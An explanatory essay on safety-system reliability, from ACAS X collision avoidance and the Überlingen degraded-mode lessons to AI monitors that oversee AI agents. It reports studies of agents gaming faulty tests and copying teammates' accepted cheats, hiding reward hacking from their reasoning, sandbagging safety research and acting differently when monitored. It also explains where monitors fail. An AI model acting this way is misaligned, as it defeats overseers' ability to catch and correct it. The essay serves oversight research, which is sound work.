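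In a simplified example, a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 1. In situation A, the chance of a collision is one in 4,000 if the system stays silent for now, and one in 40,000 if it advises a climb. The expected penalty is 2.5 for silence and 1.25 for the climb, so the system advises the climb. In situation B, each chance is one-fifth as large. The expected penalty is then 0.5 for silence and 1.05 for the climb, so the system stays silent.

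In flight, ACAS X can only estimate where the other aircraft is, so it weights the penalties in each situation by that situation's probability. With a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, the expected penalty is 1.3 for silence and 1.13 for a climb. The system would advise a climb even though B, where silence is better, is more likely.

The quality of the advice depends on the model's costs and probabilities, so developers test it on encounters that the model may represent badly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method in which a learning program controls the uncertain parts of a simulation and searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. Random simulation could take a very long time to find one. The method finds weaknesses for engineers to examine, but an unsuccessful search does not show that there are none. The paper also compares ACAS X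 with TCAS on several sets of encounters and reports that ACAS X significantly improves safety and alert rates and reverses its advice less often.

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) criticizes one earlier analysis for assuming that the other aircraft would move at random. A real pilot may be following a controller's instruction, as the Tupolev's was. Other researchers have trained a neural network to imitate the table using less memory, but the network is only an approximation, so they have to verify it as well.

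RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists TCAS version 7.1 and two forms of ACAS X as the systems that meet Europe's current requirement. ACAS X still only advises pilots, so it too can fail to prevent a collision if a crew follows a controller's instruction instead.

### Requirements for graceful degradation

The BFU judged that Zurich's radar was good enough for safe operation in fallback mode. The danger came from the combination of losses, which nobody had assessed. The company's risk managers did not know about the work.

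Operators therefore need a list of degraded modes, with the functions lost in each and what staff should do in response. The BFU recommended that maintenance procedures specify the effects on operations and the backups that remain. Listing single losses is not enough, because four safeguards, such as a second controller, a visual alert and two telephone systems, can be present or absent in 16 combinations. Planning for all of them may be impractical, but a manager could set a simpler rule, such as postponing maintenance on one safeguard while another is unavailable.

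The people who rely on a function also need a visible signal when they lose it, because a conflict alert that is off looks the same as one that has detected no conflict. The BFU recommended an indication at the workstation when the conflict alert is unavailable, and an audible warning that continues until the controller acknowledges it. It also recommended that calls switch automatically to the backup telephone when the main system is down. Neighbouring centres that might try to help need the signal too, and staff need to know when a function returns. These signals work for losses that someone can detect, but a model whose accuracy declines gradually needs separate monitoring.

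Staff should have less to do when their tools are worse. Zurich made one such adjustment, raising the minimum distance between aircraft from five nautical miles to seven. At the two aircraft's closing speed, that added about ten seconds. The missing visual alert would have given the controller almost two minutes more than he had. The BFU recommended keeping at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with another for approaches to Friedrichshafen unless a different unit took them over. The Swedish breast-screening trial applied the same principle by sending examinations to two radiologists when the AI analysis failed.

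Finally, when two advisers can give conflicting instructions, everyone needs to know in advance which one to follow. A doctor who disagrees with an AI adviser can often order another test, but the crews at Überlingen had 36 seconds. Every manual must state the agreed priority in the same terms, and crews should practise it with a simulated controller who tells them to do the opposite. Automatically sending the TCAS advice to the ground, as the BFU also recommended, would give the controller a chance to stop contradicting it.

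## AI monitors watching AI agents

The reliability of an AI agent's monitor is unusually hard to measure because the agent may behave differently when someone tests or monitors it. By contrast, a cancer looks the same on a mammogram whether or not anyone is testing the software that reads it.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Agents can work faster than people can read, so developers now commonly use another AI model to monitor them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the monitor reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both. The monitor may block an action before it does harm, or flag it for a person.

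Taylor and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor should catch mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

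*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. Building monitors this way is a concern because related language models tend to make the same mistakes. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

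### The review load

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor will flag about 10,000 harmless actions a day. If one person can review 200 a day, at 2.4 minutes each over eight hours, the company needs 50 reviewers.

If ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor flags eight of them, only one alert in 1,251 is real. The low base rate causes this, as it does with sepsis alerts. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every six working days, and a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time.

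The company could add monitors, but the effect depends on how it combines them. The table covers three hypothetical monitors that each flag 70% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones and make errors independently.

| Rule for alerting a person | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 70% | 10,000 | 50 |
| Any of the three flags the action | 97% | 29,701 | 149 |
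| At least two flag it | 78% | 298 | 2 |
| All three flag it | 34% | 1 | 1 |

Requiring two monitors to agree appears to gain a lot and lose little, as it did for the four channels at Sizewell B. But if the three monitors always made the same errors, every row would be identical to the first. Real monitors fall somewhere between that case and fully independent errors.

A company that calls its monitoring "layered" could be using any of these rules. A layer that can raise its own alarms reduces misses, while one that only re-examines earlier alarms reduces the reviewers' work but cannot catch an action that earlier layers missed.

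### What human reviewers add

People are useful reviewers partly because their mistakes differ from a model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items related to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each item, and the researchers took the most common answer. That answer was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies.

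In practice, the researchers could not get much of this benefit. They tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human's answer and the model's, but even the best rule for each set-up scored on average 0.3 percentage points below whichever of the human or the model did better alone.

The study also tested two methods of giving people AI help. The first offered three possible answers with a short reason for each. On items that the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. The second, which divided the task into smaller questions and usually filled in the answers, had a similar effect. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with one method and 84.9% with the other.

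The participants were paid online raters rather than security specialists. The researchers chose tasks that models found difficult, and they did not randomise the comparison between people with and without help. Still, the result matches doctors' experience with AI advisers. It suggests that reviewers should sometimes judge a flagged action without seeing the monitor's explanation.

Reviewers can correct a monitor's misses only if they also check some of the actions that it passed.

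### Why a clean test record is weak evidence

If a monitor catches all 299 harmful actions in a test, the zero-failure bound puts its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Testers who can prepare 20 realistic cases a week need 15 weeks to run this test. Developers replace models often, and a new version of either the agent or the monitor makes a new combination. If a new version arrives after nine weeks, the testers have 180 cases, enough for a bound of only about 1.7%, and have to start again.

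Real harmful actions are too rare to provide enough test cases. In the example with one million actions a day, the monitor misses two harmful ones. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of the unflagged actions, they have about a 0.2% chance of finding either. Even if they find nothing wrong, by the rule of three up to 0.3% of unflagged actions could still be harmful, or about 3,000 a day.

Testers therefore create harmful cases. In SHADE-Arena, they give an agent an ordinary task and a secret malicious one, then see whether a monitor notices. OpenAI also uses recorded incidents. Recorded incidents leave out any that nobody discovered, and invented cases are limited to what testers thought of. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* adds that it is often hard to tell from an agent's output whether it did the undesirable thing, so some of the answers these tests treat as correct are wrong.

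The most unusual difficulty is that the agent may react to the test. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI reported in December 2026 that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored. When this happens, failures are no longer random draws from a fixed operational profile, because testing changes the profile. A thousand tests without a failure then support a bound only on failures during testing, not on failures in use.

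A small calculation shows how much even a modest suspicion of this kind matters. Suppose an assessor initially thinks that an agent and its monitor are equally likely to be safe or unsafe together. A safe pair passes every test, and an unsafe pair eventually fails if the agent behaves normally. But the assessor sees a probability d that the agent behaves well in every test, whatever it does elsewhere. After a very long run of clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the pair is safe approaches

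1 / (1 + d).

Confidence stops rising at 95% if d is 5%, and at 83% if d is 20%. As with Salako and Zhao's doubtful reactor tests, more evidence of the same kind cannot raise it further, so the assessor needs a different kind, such as records from real use.

### Written reasoning and the effect of training

A monitor can get some of its evidence from an agent's chain of thought, because agents often state what they are about to do. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But researchers from several AI companies and institutes warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this source might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

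Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means taking forbidden shortcuts to get a good score. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

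These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a 10% drop even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule may be hard for the whole industry to keep. The *Issue Brief on Chain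 of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some proposed safety methods may require training on the reasoning, and that commercial pressure could also lead to such training.

Agents may also come to need less written reasoning, which would leave monitors with less to read. AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much a model could do without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Mathematics problems are an imperfect guide to agents' work. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected, but AISI still considers monitoring useful.

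### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testers usually examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether one agent's cheating affects the others. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to get around the test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

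When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The shared record makes this a common-cause failure. Tests on single agents would predict that, on average, 7% of a team of ten will cheat. But there is a 52% chance that at least one of the ten cheats at the start. If the team's record marks that agent's work as accepted and everyone reads it, nearly all the others cheat too, so on average about half of the agents would be cheating in the next round.

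Vaid's AI reviewer caught almost all the cheating by other agents but did not stop it from spreading. The reviewer checked each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, a sensitivity above 99%, although it was the same model as the agents it was checking. The rejected work stayed in the record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheating, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings. Warnings helped much less once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, so Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Starting again with a new agent also seems to help. Agents who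 had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but a new agent working only from those agents' notes was hardly more likely to cheat than usual.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The effect also varied with the task and the model. On a second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time.

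Cheating rates also differed among the OpenAI models. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 58% of agents running GPT-5.6 Terra cheated, compared with 86% of those running GPT-4.1 and 96% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

The choice of agent can therefore matter more than the quality of the monitor. If a monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating in that situation, about 19% of the agents would still cheat unnoticed. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. If those runs were independent, its cheating rate without a monitor is below about 3.5% by the zero-failure bound. But which models cheat more may depend on the setting. Vaid cites a study of team coding in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

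### Whether the combined reliability can be a number

Layers of imperfect monitors can be useful even if their exact reliability is unknown. A harmful plan usually takes several steps, and the monitors can catch it at any of them. If a monitor flags 30% of harmful steps and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten. If it misreads the purpose of the whole plan, its errors will be correlated, but the chance is still at least 30%. A confirmed detection is also more useful than it would be with human staff, because every copy of the agent runs the same model and the developer can check or withdraw them all.

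Developers can improve monitors, too. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it has more computing time, and better still when it can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helps.

The case against quoting a number is that nobody can measure its inputs. To estimate how many harmful actions get through, a developer has to know how often agents attempt them in real use, how many the monitors miss, and how often people respond wrongly or too late. The developer also has to know that the monitors are running. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. If 5% of agents' activity goes unmonitored and harmful actions are spread evenly across all activity, even perfect monitors will miss 5% of those actions.

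monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test claims of this kind. Their proposed claims include that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

Such claims may be hard to support because some failures leave little evidence for a monitor to find. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed cases in which a model did worse work on safety research without saying so.

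Both cases seem right, and they bear on different decisions. Imperfect monitors are worth running, but a developer should not give agents powers that would be safe only if the monitors met a target nobody has verified. Developers could follow Britain's nuclear regulator, which assumes by default that an unproven computer system fails about 30% of the times it is needed. The figure has no special validity for AI monitors, but a developer who adopted it would expect three in ten harmful actions to get through. To keep the damage from those actions small, the developer would have to limit the agents' access, keep backups and require a person's approval for anything irreversible.
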